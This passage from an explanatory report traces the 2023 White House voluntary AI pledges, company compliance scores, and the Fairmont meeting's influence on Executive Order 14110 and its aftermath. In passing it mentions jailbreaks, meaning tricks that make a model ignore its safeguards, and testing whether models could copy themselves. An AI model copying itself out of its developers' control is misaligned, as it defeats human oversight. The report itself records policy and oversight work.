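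But he thought the statement failed to distinguish research from deployment and AI in general from particular uses, as he wanted AI policy to do, and that it left the question of liability open. He argued for leaving research alone because, he said, restrictions on stem cell research had done harm. He also asked what would happen if companies did obey the vaguer principles. He did not claim that he or the other guests had helped shape the pledges.

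### How well the companies kept their word

A year after the announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the newsletter that companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta offered bounties for security flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledges specifically mentioned this risk. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities.

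The most systematic assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. They counted only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

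The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Inflection, the other original signatory, got 37%. The September group averaged 45%, and Apple, which had joined only about five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%.

Results varied even more between pledges. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the red-teaming list, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but many companies earned their points because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

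A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its pledges. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect.

High scores also call for caution. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They explained that the promise to "protect children" was too vague to support a stricter test. Their search also covered everything since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it had done before signing. Every company reported what its models could do, for instance, but this also helps to advertise them. The scores therefore measure how closely companies' public conduct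 matched the pledges, not how much the pledges changed it.

### Do the pledges still count in 2026?

The pledges probably still stand, but they have little practical effect. Trump's revocation of the executive order in January 2025 did not cancel them, because the companies had made them separately. According to the July text, the companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text doesn't specify whether state or foreign laws would count.

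In early 2025 Anthropic removed the commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honor them. With no inspector and no regular reports, outsiders have little way to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) rated leading AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures of governance and strained on the other two. However, it judged the White House pledges together with later promises and the companies' own safety policies.

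The federal government still relies on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a process for leading companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government, Fortune (2026) reported. This resembles the 2023 promises on outside testing and information sharing, but the coverage does not trace the new process to them. The section of the order that sets up the process cannot be used to create a mandatory licensing or approval system, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

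## The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023, four months after the Fairmont meeting. It dealt with nearly every subject the guests had raised, from deepfakes to visas, mostly by assigning federal agencies tasks with deadlines.

### What the order did

An executive order directs the parts of the government that the president controls. It can't authorize spending that Congress hasn't approved, and Biden could only "encourage" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act. To impose duties on private companies, he had to use powers that Congress had already given the president.

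Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents use to direct industry in emergencies. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the models' weights, and what their red-teaming found.

Until the Commerce Department set other limits, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below the general limit, so the rule, like the July pledges, was aimed at future models. Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10^20 calculations a second, also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general limit in a million seconds, or about 12 days, so the government would know from these reports who had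 the machines to build a reportable model.

Biden overstated this rule at the signing. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said companies would have to prove that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used." Section 4.2 created no approval process, so a company with alarming test results had to share them but could still release the model.

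### How the guests' requests fared

The guests put some of these requests and concerns to Biden in the room and raised others only in interviews afterwards.

| Request or concern | Raised by | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing for research | Li and Reich | Started a NAIRR pilot (5.2(a)(i)) | Partly met |
| Easier skilled immigration | Etzioni | Sped up visas and reviewed the rules (5.1) | Partly met |
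| Faked media | Harris | Commissioned guidance on labeling and detection (4.5) | Partly met |
| Discrimination and police use of AI | Buolamwini | Commissioned guidance and a report on criminal justice (7.1–7.3) | Partly met |
| Halt to airport face scans | Buolamwini | Nothing specific | Absent |
| Binding rules for agencies | Buolamwini, after the meeting | Ordered minimum safeguards (10.1(b)) | Largely met |
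| AI in education | Probably Khan | Commissioned guidance and a toolkit for schools (8(d)) | Partly met |
| Effects on children | Steyer | Addressed AI-made sexual abuse images (4.5(a)(iv)) | Mostly absent |
| AI for disabled people | Etzioni | Encouraged one small agency to give advice (7.3(d)) | Mostly absent |
| Company liability | Harris, after the meeting | No new liability | Absent |
| Global norms | Doudna | Made international cooperation a goal (2(h)) | Partly met |

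Li and Reich did well in the order. Section 5.2(a)(i) gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, but the pilot had to rely on computers and data that agencies and companies could contribute. A federal task force that included Li had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, which only Congress could provide. The day after the signing, Li said she knew of no university with more than 1,000 of the chips used to train AI, while ChatGPT had required tens of thousands, according to Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* (2023). One of her own teams had deleted video from a hospital study because it had run out of storage.

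On immigration, section 2(b) set the goal of attracting AI talent "not just to study, but to stay." One measure in section 5.1 was related to Etzioni's complaint about foreign graduates. Some exchange visitors must go home for two years before they can get most work visas or a green card. Whether this rule applies to them depends partly on a list of skills that their home countries need, and Biden asked the State Department to consider revising that list. But several of the immigration measures only required officials to "consider" a change, and Biden could not raise the legal limits on work visas and green cards.

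The order's steps on faked media had long deadlines, and none required companies to label anything. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to label and detect AI-made content, and another 180 to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If each office used all its time, the last step would come in June 2025, well after the election that worried Etzioni.

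Section 7.1(b) gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including surveillance and forensic analysis, and to recommend limits on its use. The order does not use the words "facial recognition" but addresses the subject through a cross-reference to Biden's 2022 order on policing, which had already started a review of how police used the technology. Buolamwini wanted far more than a report with recommendations.

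She fared better on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which she had wanted OMB to make binding. Section 10.1(b) directed OMB to require minimum safeguards wherever agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies would have to check for discrimination, notify people that they were using AI, and let a human reconsider a harmful decision. These rules did not apply to private companies or national security systems.

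Section 7.3(d) mainly concerned the risk that systems tracking people's eyes, hands or gait would treat disabled people unfairly, and it let the board that sets federal accessibility standards decide what action to take, if any. The order's measures for disabled people had little to do with Etzioni's idea of developing new tools for them.

The order also gave little space to Steyer's subject. At the signing, Biden said AI made social media more addictive for teenagers, but he left limits on children's data and advertising to Congress. On liability, section 8(a) only encouraged regulators to clarify how existing rules applied to AI.

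### Where the order came from

The best evidence for the meeting's influence comes from White House officials. MeriTalk reported that on 20 June one official presented the meeting as a step toward "decisive actions" on AI within weeks. *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press article by Boak and O'Brien (2023), also includes the meeting in its account of how the order came about. It reports that Biden told the advocates at the Fairmont, "This is important. Take as long as you need," which fits with the session running over.

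Boak and O'Brien used the story to show Biden's interest in AI and did not trace any part of the order to the meeting. They also described many other discussions. Biden's science advisory council focused on AI at two meetings, and so did the cabinet. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told Biden how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather. At the signing, Biden thanked "a range of experts" but did not mention San Francisco.

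A match between a guest's concern and the order is weak evidence of that guest's influence, as the example of faked media shows. Bruce Reed told the AP that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard voice cloning, and that he was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone." The AP reported that the possibility of such fakes led Biden to prioritize labeling. Harris may not have prompted this concern, because *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reported that Biden saw AI-made images of himself and his dog, along with deepfake videos, during a lesson in April, two months before Harris spoke to him at the Fairmont.

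Harris may have had more effect through his team's briefing of Reed that spring. The team told Reed that three seconds of speech was enough to copy a voice. Reed repeated that figure to the AP, and Biden used it at the signing. This isn't conclusive evidence of Harris's influence, because Microsoft researchers had published a system in January 2023 that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample.

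Other requests also built on earlier work. Stanford's institute had promoted a resource like the NAIRR for years, and Li said in Connecticut Public's *Why one AI expert was pleased Biden addressed AI* (2024) that her side had started working with the White House in 2019, under Trump. The school toolkit built on a report that the Education Department had published in May 2023. On 4 May, the White House had announced that OMB would draft rules on agencies' use of AI that summer, so work on the safeguards Buolamwini wanted had started before she asked for them.

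Several others claimed some credit for those safeguards. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said it had been asking since April for a government-wide approach based on the Blueprint. *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2023) praised the administration for heeding a letter that Jayapal, Senator Ed Markey and colleagues had sent in October. Congressman Ted Lieu pointed to his own July letter. Labor and civil rights groups also put significant pressure on the White House, according to Boak and O'Brien. These claims don't prove influence either, but together they make it hard to attribute the safeguards to one meeting.

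Barack Obama had a more direct role. His aides told Landers and Barr that he had met AI industry leaders and members of Congress and had helped Biden's team with the plan. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, called his advice "critical." TheBlaze, citing NBC News, reported that Biden had asked Obama to consult with White House staff after the two spoke by phone in June, and that Obama kept in touch with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Obama's aides have reason to play up his importance, but Zients's statement supports their account. No official is known to have given any of the Fairmont guests similar credit.

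Organizations funded by Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also influenced the order. The foundation gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Two of the center's experts, Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, joined the Biden administration around early 2021. Matheny later left to run the RAND Corporation, a research organization that also received money from the foundation. POLITICO reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft the order. Funding and job changes don't show who wrote a particular clause. But this network had long worked on AI and national security, so it is a more likely source of the reporting rule in section 4.2 than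 the Fairmont guests, none of whom is known to have asked Biden for one.

The strongest sign of the meeting's influence would be a detailed provision that matched an unusual request. Etzioni's proposal for disabled people was probably the least common request, and the order included almost nothing from it. The requests that the order reflected more fully already had support inside the government or Congress. The meeting may have made Biden keener on some of them, which would be hard to detect in the text, but the order would probably have covered the same subjects anyway.

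### Reactions

Groups worried about AI's existing harms were mostly relieved. Maya Wiley, who had attended the vice president's July meeting, said she was gratified that the administration had taken civil rights groups seriously. The White House (2023) published her statement the next day in a collection of 27, which includes statements from Microsoft, Google's parent company and several unions, but none from the Fairmont guests. The privacy group EPIC (2023) also applauded the order, including its provisions on discrimination.

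Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group, thought it unclear whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly from law enforcement's use of AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who worked on the administration's AI principles, told the AP that police and border agencies' use of AI had been one of the hardest problems for the government.

Industry groups and conservatives objected that the order would slow American companies. NetChoice, a trade association for large technology platforms, called it an "AI red-tape wish list." Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, feared a "back-door regulatory regime," according to the institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*. Section 4.3 provides some support for this concern. It required officials to incorporate a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines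 for power grids and other critical infrastructure, and then take steps to make parts of those guidelines mandatory.

Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, told a House committee that the order imposed new burdens without authorization from Congress. His objection applies best to the reporting rule, since Biden had used a 1950 law to regulate a technology that Congress had not addressed. It is weaker against the many provisions that only assigned work to agencies. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) went further and accused Biden of turning a neutral standards agency into a weapon.

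Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors light regulation, had a milder objection. He praised the White House for consulting across agencies, but told the Washington Examiner that it would be better for Congress and the White House to agree on something, according to ITIF's *Biden Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Faces Enforcement Obstacles* (2023). In *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* (2023), Hodan Omaar, an analyst at ITIF's data policy center, the Center for Data Innovation, welcomed the guidance on red-teaming and watermarking.

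The Fairmont guests who commented were positive about the order. Steyer called it "a very important step" in a statement from Common Sense Media (2023) and backed Biden's call for a privacy law to protect children. Buolamwini found it "quite comprehensive" but weak on biometric rights, according to Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023). She wanted people to be able to use government services without a face scan. She said travelers' reports to her organization did not match the TSA's stated practices, such as clear signs at checkpoints. She rejected NetChoice's complaint, comparing it to carmakers' resistance to seat belts.

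### What happened after the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The revocation ended the order's instructions but did not automatically cancel programs and guidance that agencies had already produced. The reporting rule was more vulnerable because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not completed it.

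The NAIRR continued under President Trump. NSF had launched the pilot in January 2024 with help from other agencies and technology companies, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported building a lasting organization to run it. In July 2023, members of both parties in Congress had introduced a bill to establish the full NAIRR, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

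Li saw Biden again at his State of the Union address in March 2024. She told NPR that he recognized her and, when she congratulated him on mentioning AI, replied, "we have to keep it safe," according to Connecticut Public. She recalled urging a "moonshot mentality" toward public investment the previous June. But in the speech Biden asked Congress to ban AI voice impersonation and did not mention computing power for researchers. A robocall imitating his voice had gone out to New Hampshire voters that January, giving him a more immediate reason to seek the ban than anything he had heard at the Fairmont.

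The rules for agencies changed more. OMB issued them in March 2024 and gave agencies until December to adopt the safeguards or, in most cases, stop using the systems that lacked them. In April 2025, Trump's OMB replaced the rules with a memorandum that put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. It kept some of the structure, including a chief AI officer at each major agency and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, but dropped much of the equity language that came from the Blueprint.

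Buolamwini never got the halt to airport face scans that she wanted. When OMB's first rules came out, the White House said travelers would still be able to refuse a scan without losing their place in line. That met her demand for a choice, at least formally, but the TSA kept extending the scans to more airports in 2024 and 2025. Senators from both parties proposed a bill to restrict the scans, but it had not become law by the end of 2025.

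Policy moved toward Etzioni's request, then away from it. The State Department revised its list of skills in December 2024, which freed many exchange visitors from the two-year rule. But in September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers commonly use to hire foreign graduates in technology.

Some of the guests' concerns also came up in California, whose governor, Gavin Newsom, had sat in on the Fairmont meeting. In September 2024, he vetoed a bill, which Li had opposed, that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and let the state sue them over serious harm. He then asked Li and two other scholars, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a report on how the state should regulate advanced AI. They published it in June 2025 and recommended more openness from companies, protection for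 whistleblowers and a system for reporting dangerous incidents. That September, Newsom signed a law that included versions of all three and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster similar in purpose to the one Li had asked Biden for. Newsom had heard her make that request in 2023, but she was already one of the state's best-known AI scientists, and he does not seem to have linked her appointment to the meeting.
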